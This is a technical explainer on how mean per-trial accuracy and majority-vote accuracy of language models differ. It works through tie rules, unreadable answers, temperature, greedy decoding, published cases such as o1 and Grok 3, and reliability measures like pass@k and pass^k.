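With two answers at 55% and 45%, a majority vote needs about 270 trials to be right 95% of the time, fewer than half the number that the general guarantee requires. A vote of 100 trials would be right about 84% of the time. If the top two answers have 40% and 30%, the same 10-point lead, and the remaining trials are spread thinly over many others, about 190 trials are enough. At 20% and 10%, about 80 are enough. Li and Long also point out that a given lead is easier to detect when errors are spread over many answers, because fewer trials add noise to the difference between the top two.

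This casts doubt on Bay and Yearick's rule of thumb, which is to run about as many trials as the "effective number of answers", defined as 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. If two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%, the effective number is almost exactly 2, but a vote needs nearly 6,800 trials to pick the more likely answer 95% of the time. The rule may suit a typical problem, but it fails when the top answers are almost equally likely.

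Tests with five or ten trials per scenario therefore measure the accuracy of a small vote, which can be well below or above the ceiling. But few scenarios need hundreds of trials, because in many one answer is far ahead. Komiyama and colleagues saved trials by stopping each vote once the evidence for the leading answer was strong enough. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three trials per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed vote of ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed vote of 100.

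### One set of votes under four rules

Two testers can get different results from the same trials if their scoring rules differ. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 5.5 and nine trials give "6" three times, "5.5" twice, "11/2" twice and no readable answer twice.

| Rule | Votes that decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer, with equal values grouped | 4 for 5.5, 3 for 6 | Correct |
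| Most frequent answer, compared as exact text | 3 for "6", 2 for "5.5", 2 for "11/2" | Wrong |
| More than half of all trials | 4 of 9 | Wrong |
| More than half of readable trials | 4 of 7 | Correct |

A score's name doesn't always show which rule a tester used. In Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, the "mode" option takes the most frequent result and the "majority" option requires more than half. The documentation of AISBench, another testing framework, describes its cons@k score as majority-voting accuracy, but a problem passes only if more than half of the trials are correct. In the software library Scorio, the "maj_at_k" function also requires more than half, while the "majority_vote" function picks the most frequent answer.

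An answer with more than half of the votes always wins a plurality vote, so plurality accuracy can't be lower than the score under a more-than-half rule if all trials are readable and all correct trials count as the same answer. Gui and colleagues compared the two rules on nine-trial votes in 104 combinations of models and tasks. Plurality accuracy was higher by a median of 5.8 percentage points.

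### Ties and even numbers of trials

An odd number of trials prevents ties only when there are two possible answers. With more than two, three trials can give three different answers, and five can split 2–2–1. When a correct answer ties with t − 1 others, Gui and colleagues give it a credit of 1/t, its chance of winning a random draw. Scorio picks the tied answer that appeared first. If the trials are independent, this gives the same result on average, because every order of the answers is equally likely.

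Counting ties as failures can reverse the conclusion that voting improves accuracy. In the scattered scenario, a vote of five trials is right 50.9% of the time if ties are broken at random, but only 39.4% if ties count as failures, which is slightly below the accuracy of a single trial. The tie rule matters less as the number of trials in each vote grows. In the nine-trial votes of Li and Long, the correct answer tied for the lead on 1% of problems for one model and 2% for the other.

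An even number of trials is also more useful here than with two answers, where a vote of four is exactly as accurate as a vote of three. In the scattered scenario, the fourth trial raises accuracy from 44.8% to 48.6%. A vote of two is never more accurate than a single trial, however many answers there are, because the two trials either agree or tie, and breaking ties at random is equivalent to always picking one of the two trials at random.

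### Unreadable and missing answers

A trial may end without an answer that the scoring software can read, because the model refused, ran out of space or ignored the requested format. The tester can count such a trial as no vote or as a vote for a wrong answer. If one trial out of three is correct and the other two are unreadable, the correct answer wins when unreadable trials don't count and loses 2–1 when they count as votes for the same wrong answer.

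The rule for counting unreadable answers makes little difference when such answers are rare. Gui and colleagues found that it changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points on SuperGPQA and GPQA. It had a much larger effect on an older set of answers in which about 23% were unreadable. On Snarks, a test with two options per question, the older open-weight model Vicuna-13B was right in 28.2% of trials. A vote of nine trials was right 68.3% of the time if unreadable answers were excluded, but 19.2% if they all counted as votes for the same wrong answer.

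That mean trial accuracy of 28.2% counts unreadable trials as wrong. The higher voting score excludes them, which accounts for part of the 40-point gap between the two figures. This mismatch can easily arise because tools treat such trials differently. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect scores both wrong and missing answers as zero and keeps them in the total, whereas Scorio skips invalid answers when it takes a vote. Komiyama and colleagues also removed unreadable answers and note that this helped some of the weaker models. Testers who report both figures should state how each one handles these trials.

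### Answers in different words

Before counting votes, the software must extract an answer from each response and decide which answers are the same. If it treats equivalent forms of the correct answer as different, it splits their votes, and a wrong answer can win. In one problem that Gui and colleagues examined, four trials gave "11/2" and nine gave "5.5". Their software counted these separately, although both were correct.

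*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that grouping equivalent answers can make a correct answer the plurality winner when it would otherwise have lost. The software must group wrong answers by the same rule. If it used the answer key to combine only the correct ones, it would give them an advantage they could not have in real use, where there is no answer key. In the mathematics tests of Gui and colleagues, combining all correct answers in this way raised accuracy by less than one point.

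Answer extraction had a much larger effect in one case. For the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a nine-trial vote was 54.9% accurate when a mathematical parser extracted the answers. Accuracy fell to 37.4% when only the last boxed answer was accepted, as the usual format requires, because 36.5% of responses had no usable box. The two methods differed by about a tenth of a percentage point for a further-trained version of the model, which nearly always used the box. Li and Long therefore define the tested system to include the extraction software and the tie-breaking rule as well as the model.

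Some tasks don't allow a vote of this kind. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, exclude coding tasks because there is no efficient way to tell whether two differently written programs are equivalent. A tester can still count the coding scenarios on which more than half of the programs pass, but that count doesn't measure the accuracy of a vote among programs.

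## What tests that report both figures have found

Published gaps between mean trial accuracy and majority-vote accuracy range from zero to about 16 percentage points. The gaps are largest in contest mathematics, where a model often fails some trials of a problem it usually solves, and smallest in classification tasks where a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, in almost every trial.

Voting among a model's own answers goes back to self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. The method randomly samples several solutions to a problem, which can follow different lines of reasoning, and selects the most common final answer. Developers later used the same vote to score models on tests, and often call the result cons@64, short for consensus among 64 samples.

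### OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. An appendix gives the average score for one sample and the score for a vote among 64 for o1 and two other OpenAI models. The tests are the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

| Test | Model | One trial, % | Vote of 64, % | Gain, points |
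|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| AIME 2024 | o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 12.1 |
| AIME 2024 | o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 8.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 50.6 | 56.1 | 5.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | o1-preview | 73.3 | 78.3 | 5.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 0.7 |

The two AIME scores for o1 give a rough idea of its success probabilities (q). Its majority-vote score of 83.3% is equivalent to 25 of the contest's 30 problems. If both scores come from the same answers, q can be at most about one half on each of the five problems the vote missed, so the average q on the other 25 must lie between about 79% and 89%. The vote removed the failed trials on those 25 problems.

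On GPQA Diamond, o1 was wrong in 22.7% of single trials and 22.0% of majority votes. The published totals don't show whether o1 answered nearly every question the same way each time or whether gains from voting on some questions cancelled losses on others.

The table's majority-vote score of 78.3% for o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, which puts it ahead of o1, is probably an error. OpenAI also gives scores by subject, and the test has 19 biology, 93 chemistry and 86 physics questions. Weighted by these numbers, o1-preview's majority-vote scores in the three subjects (73.7%, 60.2% and 89.5%) average 74.2%, four points below the stated total. The same calculation gives 78.3% for o1 and reproduces the stated single-trial totals for both models. Based on the subject scores, voting added only about one point for either model, and o1 stayed ahead.

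Voting lowered o1's score in biology, from 69.2% on single trials to 68.4%. The subject had 19 questions, so the difference is about a seventh of one question.

OpenAI also had a trained scoring program, rather than a vote, pick the best of 1,000 answers to each AIME problem, which raised o1's score to 93%. The program could pick a correct answer that was not the most common one, so the 93% figure describes a different system from the one that scored 74% or 83%.

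### The dispute over Grok 3's chart

In February 2025, a comparison between companies turned on the difference between the two scores. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that its new model had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a contest released only a week earlier, and labelled the result cons@64. A chart in the announcement set the Grok 3 models' vote scores beside a score for OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, that came from single trials. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives these figures:

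| Model | One trial, % | Vote of 64, % |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6 | not on the chart |

On single trials, o3-mini scored more than nine points higher than Grok 3. A chart of the two models' scores showed Grok 3 nearly seven points ahead because it compared Grok 3's majority vote over 64 answers per problem with a single answer from o3-mini. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini's majority-vote score.

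Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the accusation completely wrong. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* quotes him as replying, "We just used the same method you guys used." He had a point about the method, since OpenAI had also published scores based on votes of 64. But OpenAI's appendix on o1 gave both scores for every model on AIME, so readers could compare the models on the same measure. Readers can't calculate o3-mini's missing vote score from its 86.6%, because the gain from voting depends on how q varies between problems.

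Voting also reversed the order of xAI's models. Grok 3 mini led by almost five points on single trials, but Grok 3 led by 2.5 points after the vote. Grok 3's gain of 16 points implies that most of its errors were chance failures. By the same reasoning as for o1, its average q was roughly 80% on the problems the vote got right, and the vote got only the equivalent of two out of 30 problems wrong.

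Not every comparison in the announcement depended on the choice of score. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article on the release, Grok 3 mini even in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on the previous year's contest.

### Temperature and the size of the gain

Developers' announcements seldom include enough detail to explain a gap. Liu provides more in the study that also produced the two-trial limit on voting gains. Three small models answered yes-or-no questions from two older language tests: QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. Each model ran at three temperatures, with five trials on each of 8,192 scenarios per test. Seven of the 18 settings show the pattern:

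| Test and model | Temperature | One trial, % | Correctness correlation | Gain from 3 votes, points | Gain from 5 votes, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 65.34 | 0.87 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 62.16 | 0.43 | +1.47 | +1.92 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 60.15 | 0.23 | +1.73 | +2.57 |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini | 0.2 | 82.96 | 0.87 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini | 2.0 | 80.19 | 0.52 | +1.34 | +1.98 |
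| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 84.16 | 0.98 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 83.86 | 0.87 | +0.05 | +0.14 |

At temperature 0.2, two trials of Llama on QQP disagreed on about 6% of scenarios, so voting could change little. At temperature 2, they disagreed on about 37%. Voting over three trials could then have changed the score by up to 18 points, but it raised it by only 1.7. Much of the added disagreement must have come from scenarios with q near one half, where voting has little effect, or below one half, where it lowers accuracy.

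Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2 lowered Llama's single-trial accuracy by about five points, and five votes recovered only half of that. Llama scored about 62.7% with five votes at temperature 2, against 65.3% with a single trial at 0.2. The single trial at 0.2 scored higher in five of the six combinations of model and test, though for Qwen the difference is too small to matter. The exception is Phi on QQP, where five votes at temperature 2 scored about 0.6 points higher.

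Qwen was the most accurate of the three models on both tests, and at any temperature it gained at most 0.17 points from five votes on QNLI and 0.04 on QQP. Phi also scored high on QNLI at temperature 2, with 80%, but it gained two points because more of its errors varied from trial to trial.

The choice between the two figures can change a ranking. On QNLI, Phi at temperature 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama at temperature 0.2 on single trials, but 0.37 points ahead with three votes and 1.04 points ahead with five. Because the models ran at different temperatures, this reversal is little evidence of which is better. At temperature 0.2 without voting, Phi beat Llama by about two points and scored slightly higher than it did at temperature 2 with five votes.

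Liu measured larger gains in two more experiments, designed to give voting more room to improve accuracy. Llama judged longer pairs of questions at temperature 2, and three votes added 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 4.8. Phi answered QNLI questions at temperature 2, with the wording of the request drawn at random for each trial, and three votes added 4.7 points, with an interval of 3.4 to 5.9. Both experiments used 1,024 scenarios.

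Majority voting recovered only part of the accuracy that Phi lost when the wording varied. With random wording, its accuracy rose from 76.5% on single trials to 81.2% with three votes. A matched control that used one direct wording for the same scenarios scored 84.3% on single trials.

The effect is clearer in a simulation from the same study, in which Liu assigned each QQP trial at random to Llama at temperature 2 or, slightly more often, to Qwen at 0.2. A majority vote over five trials would add 5.2 points, the largest gain of any mixture in the search. That would bring accuracy to 77.9%, but Qwen alone scored 81.2% with one trial.

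The voting rule affected accuracy on a test with many possible answers. Qwen3-14B answered 496 school mathematics problems from GSM8K nine times each and averaged 91.9% on single trials. Its accuracy by vote was 92.7% when the correct answer needed more than half of the nine votes, and 93.3% when it needed only a plurality.

### Six scenarios in a car's control screen

Some studies don't report either score as such, but publish results from which readers can calculate both. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) describe a system of language-model agents that tests the touchscreen software in cars. The system follows a one-sentence instruction, operates the screen and reports whether the function works (OK) or is faulty (BUG). A run can also end in an error without a verdict. They ran six scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure how much the results vary.

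| Scenario | Correct verdict | OK | BUG | Error | Correct trials | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status bar | OK | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | right |
| Bluetooth switch | OK | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | right |
| System settings | OK | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | right |
| Search for the Seats app | OK | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | right |
| Wi-Fi access point | OK | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | wrong |
| Language selection | BUG | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | right |

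Mean trial accuracy is 80.0% (24 of 30 trials), and majority-vote accuracy is 83.3% (5 of 6 scenarios). The vote removes two isolated errors and discards one isolated success, a net gain of one trial in 30. The Wi-Fi scenario ends in a tie between two wrong outcomes, so the vote is wrong however the tie is broken. Leaving out the runs without a verdict doesn't change the result, because BUG still outnumbers OK two to one.

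The article also reports that 25 of the 30 runs (83.3%) agreed with the most common outcome for their scenario. This figure matches majority-vote accuracy only by coincidence. It measures consistency and would be just as high if the most common outcomes were all wrong.

With six scenarios, each verdict changes majority-vote accuracy by almost 17 points, so a gap of 3.3 points is very weak evidence that voting helps. The six scenarios also don't represent the whole test. When the system first ran all 30 scenarios, once each and with the same model, it gave the correct verdict on 12 (40%).

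### Ten runs of a peer-review test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, found almost no benefit from voting. They asked models to judge biomedical articles from their abstracts and compared the answers with those of experts on a recommendation website. One task was to decide whether to recommend an article, and the other was to rate a recommended article from 1 to 3. Before the main experiment, they ran eight models at temperature zero with four types of prompt, ten times each, on 100 articles per task.

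| Task | Vote better than one run | Same | Vote worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend or not | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Rating from 1 to 3 | 8 | 15 | 9 |

The average gain from majority voting across the 32 combinations of model and prompt was under 0.3 points in both tasks. Most models were very consistent. Average Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance, was 0.89 for recommendations and 0.76 for ratings. With some prompts, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same rating to every article in all ten runs, so voting could not change the result. Their accuracy in those cases was between 28% and 38%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three ratings.

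The baseline in this comparison is one run, not the mean of all ten, so chance can raise or lower the measured gain. The largest gain on recommendations was 6 points, from 67% in one run to 73% by vote, for GPT-5 with randomly chosen examples in the prompt. Its kappa of 0.80 implies that two runs disagreed on at most about 10 of the 100 articles. If the trials were independent, one run's accuracy would then have a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points. A good part of the gain could therefore come from a baseline run that scored below the mean, and baseline runs that scored above it could hide gains elsewhere. Such errors tend to cancel in the average over 32 combinations, so the finding of little overall benefit is more reliable than any single comparison.

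Wu and colleagues note that earlier research by Mike Thelwall found an advantage in averaging several runs. An average can preserve small differences between numerical scores that a vote discards. Wu and colleagues suggest that Thelwall's tasks may also have differed from their own.

### Errors that repeat in contract reading

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of why voting can fail to help. Each scenario is a statement about a confidentiality contract, and the model decides whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Four systems each answered 30 scenarios, one per contract, 12 times, using identical requests. The study took the majority vote of every possible set of three answers out of the 12 and averaged the results, so the result didn't depend on which three answers were drawn.

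| System | Right in all 12 trials | Same wrong answer in all 12 | Mixed | Mean trial accuracy, % | Vote of 3, % | Gain, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 24 | 5 | 1 | 80.6 | 80.2 | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25 | 5 | 0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 0 (0 to 0) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 2 | 6 | 81.7 | 81.8 | +0.1 (−1.4 to +1.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 82.5 | 82.9 | +0.4 (0 to +1.2) |

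Gemini was either right in every trial of a scenario or wrong in every trial, so voting had no effect. Jev, a service built for choosing among fixed options, and Claude Sonnet 5 each had one scenario with a mix of right and wrong answers. The published averages imply that Jev was right on its mixed scenario in 2 of 12 trials. A majority vote of three answers drawn from those 12 is correct only 4.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a single answer. Sonnet was right on its mixed scenario in 9 of 12 trials, and voting raised its chance of being correct from 75% to 87%. Each change is about 12 percentage points on one of 30 scenarios, so voting lowered Jev's overall accuracy by 0.4 points and raised Sonnet's by the same amount. Terra had six mixed scenarios, but voting corrected 2.04% of answers and turned 1.95% from right to wrong, a net gain of 0.09 points.

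The study repeated the comparison with four versions of the request, which differed in how many statements the model saw and how many answers it had to give. Voting among three answers to different versions added 0.2 to 1.1 points. All eight ranges for the gain, four for each design, include zero.

That result is weaker evidence against voting than it may appear. The ranges come from redrawing the 30 contracts at random, with repeats, thousands of times. A redraw leaves out any particular contract about 36% of the time. If a system has only one mixed scenario, the gain is exactly zero in every redraw that omits it, so the range must include zero. Three of the eight ranges have zero at one end for this reason. The range for Gemini's identical requests has no width, but 30 scenarios can't establish that the gain would be zero on other contracts.

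Results were similar on a further 93 contracts. Voting across different versions of the request changed accuracy by −1.0 points for Jev, +0.4 for Gemini, −0.7 for Terra and −0.6 for Sonnet, and all four ranges again included zero. In some scenarios, a model gave the same wrong answer in all 12 trials, so voting among those answers could not have corrected it. These scenarios accounted for 74% of Jev's errors, 61% of Gemini's, 43% of Terra's and 42% of Sonnet's. Three votes also cost three times as much as one.

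Varying the request raised Sonnet's accuracy more than voting did. On the 30 original scenarios, the number that Sonnet got wrong with the same answer every time fell from five to one when the request varied. Mean trial accuracy rose from 82.5% to 85.3%, and the accuracy of the vote of three rose from 82.9% to 85.9%. The range for the change in mean trial accuracy is −1.4 to +7.8 points, so the increase may be due to chance. But varied prompts would need this kind of effect to raise the ceiling on majority-vote accuracy.

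### How reports state their scores

A reader who sees two scores called "single" and "majority" can't assume that they mean the same thing in different reports.

| Source | Trials per scenario | Score without a vote | Rule for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 in the vote | average for one sample | most common answer |
| Liu, yes-or-no tests | 5 | mean of all 5 trials | more than half, averaged over all sets of 3 or 5 |
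| Wu and colleagues | 10 | one run | majority of 10 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 12 | mean of all 12 trials | at least 2 of 3, averaged over all sets of 3 |

Labels can be incomplete even within one announcement. xAI marks Grok 3's 93.3% as a vote of 64 answers, then gives 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on a coding test without stating how many answers each score used. One vote on each of 30 problems would give a score in steps of 3.3 points, so Grok 3 mini's vote score of 90.8% must have involved some averaging, perhaps over several votes or tied answers. The main text of OpenAI's announcement says that GPT-4o solved 12% of AIME problems on average, which matches neither the 9.3% nor the 13.4% in its appendix.

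Two of the 2026 studies compare all their models on one trial per scenario and repeat trials on only a subset of the scenarios. Wu and colleagues chose single runs for the full experiment because voting had added little in the trial with 100 articles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ranked ten systems on 2,091 judgments, with one request per contract, then ran repeated trials on a smaller set.

Azevedo and colleagues' main result is the accuracy after selective reruns, rather than a mean or a majority vote. After the first pass through the 30 scenarios, a stronger model repeated every scenario that had ended in a BUG verdict or an error, while OK verdicts were kept. The number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 20. They report this as 71.4% accuracy, which excludes two scenarios that never produced a verdict. Counting those two as failures gives 66.7%.

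## Which figure describes a single decision in use

Most products built on a language model send it each request once and act on the reply. Mean trial accuracy describes such a system, while majority-vote accuracy describes one that sends each request k times and acts on the most common answer. The two systems can differ in accuracy, speed and cost even when they use the same model.

### Why a single call follows the per-trial rate

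Mean trial accuracy estimates the chance that a single call in use is right, provided that scenarios occur in the same proportions as in the test. That chance is the average of q, the probability that a single call is right on a given scenario.

The twenty-scenario example from the first section shows how the majority score can mislead. Suppose the observed shares are the true success probabilities. The system receives 1,000 requests, 50 for each scenario, and calls the model once per request.

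| Scenarios | Success probability | Result of the vote in the test | Requests in use | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | passed | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.8 | passed | 200 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.4 | failed | 200 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | failed | 100 | 0 |
| **20** | | **14 passed** | **1,000** | **740** |

The mean trial accuracy of 74% correctly predicts the total of 740 correct decisions, while the majority score of 70% predicts 700. The majority score is further off for individual scenarios. It counts four scenarios as correct although the model was wrong on each in one trial out of five, and these produce 40 errors in use. It counts four others as wrong although the model was right on each in two trials out of five, and these produce 80 correct decisions. The 40 errors partly offset the 80 correct decisions, so the overall gap is only four points.

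The gap can be much wider. A single Grok 3 answer to an AIME 2025 problem has about a 23% chance of being wrong, more than three times the error rate implied by the model's majority-vote score over 64 answers.

The per-trial rate is an average across scenarios, so it is a suitable forecast for a request the user knows nothing specific about. If the request clearly resembles the scenarios where the model is right in 40% of trials, 40% is the better forecast.

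### When the majority score is the right one

If the system in use takes a vote, its accuracy is the majority-vote accuracy for the same number of trials, temperature and tie rule. A score from a vote over 64 trials gives little information about a product that votes over three. Liu therefore recommends comparing models at the number of trials per vote that the user intends to run.

The user also pays for each answer in a vote. In Zhang and colleagues' contract-reading tests, where voting barely changed accuracy, a majority vote over three answers from GPT-5.6 Terra cost about $0.0086 per decision. A vote over answers to three differently worded requests cost about $0.020, because those requests asked for more output.

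The majority vote also suits studies of which answer a model favours. For example, a researcher testing whether a model leans towards a common misconception would treat an occasional different answer as noise. The share of trials giving each answer still adds information, because it shows how strongly the model favours one answer, and a vote over only a few trials can misidentify the favoured answer.

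### Temperature zero as an endless vote

A tester who sets the temperature to zero gets one answer per scenario, but is still in effect choosing the majority-vote score when the whole answer is a single token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which would also win a vote among unlimited trials at temperature 1.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives two examples of the effect on a true-or-false test. In the first, the success probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their mean is 1/2. At temperature zero, every probability above 1/2 becomes 1 and every probability below 1/2 becomes 0. Half the scenarios lie on each side, so the mean stays at 1/2.

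In the second example, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. Three quarters of that range lies above 1/2, so majority voting turns three quarters of the scenarios into certain successes and raises the score to 3/4. A single call at temperature 1 is still right only 2/3 of the time.

Miller is mainly concerned with noise. Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between trials but pushes the scenarios' success probabilities further apart. Their variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4 in the first example and from 1/27 to 3/16 in the second, and rerunning the same scenarios cannot reduce the uncertainty from this variance. Miller advises testers not to change the temperature unless they want to study the model at the new setting. If answers are one token long and the provider reveals the probability of the correct token, testers can read q without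 sampling. The average of q over the scenarios is the per-trial rate.

Lowering the temperature partway works like a small vote. With two possible tokens, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes a success probability of q to

q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

This turns 0.8 into 0.94, 0.6 into 0.69 and 0.4 into 0.31. All three are within about a percentage point of what a majority vote over five trials would give.

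A score at temperature zero is the correct single-call figure for a product that runs at temperature zero. Almost every q is then 0 or 1 (rounding can change the answer in near-ties), so mean and majority-vote accuracy are almost equal. Testing at zero is a mistake if the product will run at a higher temperature.

### Why long reasoning breaks the equivalence

Many models now write pages of working before they answer, and choosing the most probable token at each step may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts a problem with one of three methods, chosen with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first always leads to a wrong answer and the other two always lead to the right one. Greedy decoding picks the first method and is always wrong, a sampled trial is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote over unlimited trials is always right.

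Greedy decoding can also trap a model in a loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, explain one way this happens. Suppose that in a model's training text, an argument moves on to its next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model hasn't learned which of five possible next steps is right, it splits the 70% evenly among them, at 14% each. The restatement, at 30%, is then the most probable continuation, so greedy decoding chooses it, and may do so again each time the model reaches a similar point.

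One study ran open reasoning models 20 times on each problem from two years of the AIME contest, and counted a response as looping if the same long phrase appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Loops were more common on harder problems. With greedy decoding, another small model looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Higher temperatures largely removed the loops, although the smaller models still wrote longer responses than the larger ones.

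Looping can greatly lower a model's score under greedy decoding. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the scores were 12.7% and 31.5%. The greedy responses often looped or reached the length limit before giving an answer. On programming tasks, however, Qwen2-7B scored far higher with greedy decoding than with sampling, so a greedy score can be far above or far below the single-call rate.

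The difference is sometimes small. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding with temperature 0.6 for two combinations of model and task, and accuracy changed by less than 7 points in both. But each combination had 60 scenarios, so 7 points is only about four of them.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, report all three figures for the same models. Eight models answered 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, once with greedy decoding and then, in most cases, 20 times at temperature 0.7. The averages, in percent, were:

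| Material supplied with the question | Greedy answer | Mean trial accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| An expert's explanation with one distracting sentence | 94.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Passages from a radiology reference site | 80.8 | 80.4 | 81.2 |

The two figures differ by at most a point, probably because the models seldom changed their answers between trials. Each reply was a single letter, and the models that don't reason at length could write no more than 10 tokens.

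Companies that release reasoning models usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). For a product that follows this advice, repeated trials at the recommended temperature measure the accuracy of a single call, but a greedy run does not.

### When every use has to be right

A system may face the same request many times, and its owner may need every reply to be correct. If the trials are independent, the chance that all m replies to one scenario are correct is qᵐ. At q = 0.8, this chance is 64% for two replies, 33% for five and 11% for ten.

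The average of this chance over a test is the pass^k measure, where k is the number of uses. The table compares pass^k with pass@k, majority-vote accuracy and mean trial accuracy at five trials, in percent. The last column gives values for the twenty-scenario example, with its shares taken as true success probabilities.

| Figure | q = 0.8 | q = 0.4 | Twenty scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five correct (pass@5) | over 99.9 | 92.2 | 88.4 |
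| Majority of five correct | 94.2 | 31.7 | 75.2 |
| One trial correct | 80.0 | 40.0 | 74.0 |
| All five correct (pass^5) | 32.8 | 1.0 | 56.8 |

Pass@k suits work where a check, such as a set of software tests, can pick out a correct attempt. Without such a check, the user has several answers and no way to know which is right. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time.

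The pass^k measure comes from a test of customer-service agents by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. An agent talks to a customer, played by a second language model, and uses software tools to change orders or flight bookings under a company's rules. A trial succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has given the customer all the required information. If c of n trials on a task succeed, the test estimates the two measures for that task as

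pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and averages each over all tasks. With four successes in five trials, pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%, because 6 of the 10 possible pairs of trials contain two successes. Pass@2 is 100%, since no pair contains two failures. At k = 1, both formulas give c/n, and the average over tasks is mean trial accuracy.

GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single trials on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was under 25%. The agent ran at temperature 0, so much of the variation probably came from the simulated customer, which ran at temperature 1 and could phrase the same request differently each time. Real users also vary their phrasing, so running an agent at temperature 0 doesn't guarantee consistent service.

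When tasks differ in difficulty, a test's pass^k (the average of qᵏ) is higher than the average q raised to the power k, so the mean alone is not enough to estimate it. In the twenty-scenario example, 0.74⁵ is 22%, while pass^5 is 57%. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). That calculation holds for a single task with a q of 0.75.

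If one scenario is picked at random and comes up five times, all five replies are right 57% of the time, compared with 22% if five scenarios are each picked at random. A company that runs the same routine task every night needs the first figure, and one that handles a queue of unrelated requests needs the second.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents passed 19.3% of individual runs, and passed all five runs in 13.8% of five-run sequences on the same task. If every task had the same 19.3% chance of success, they would have passed all five runs in fewer than one in 3,000 sequences. Most successes came from tasks that the agents passed reliably, but of the 24 tasks they passed at least once, they passed only 12 every time.

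Rankings can depend on the measure used. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once (pass@20), at 93.9%, but solved only 17.6% in all 20 trials (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single trials, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%, behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. Astra's successes were concentrated in tasks it solved every time. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 were equal, so it solved each task in all three trials or in none.

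The pass^20 figures for the business tasks are somewhat high. They come from raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes and one failure contributes 0.36. GPT-5.2's published pass^20 is 11.75%, but it completed 44 of the 507 tasks in all 20 trials, or 8.7%, which is what the τ-bench formula would give.

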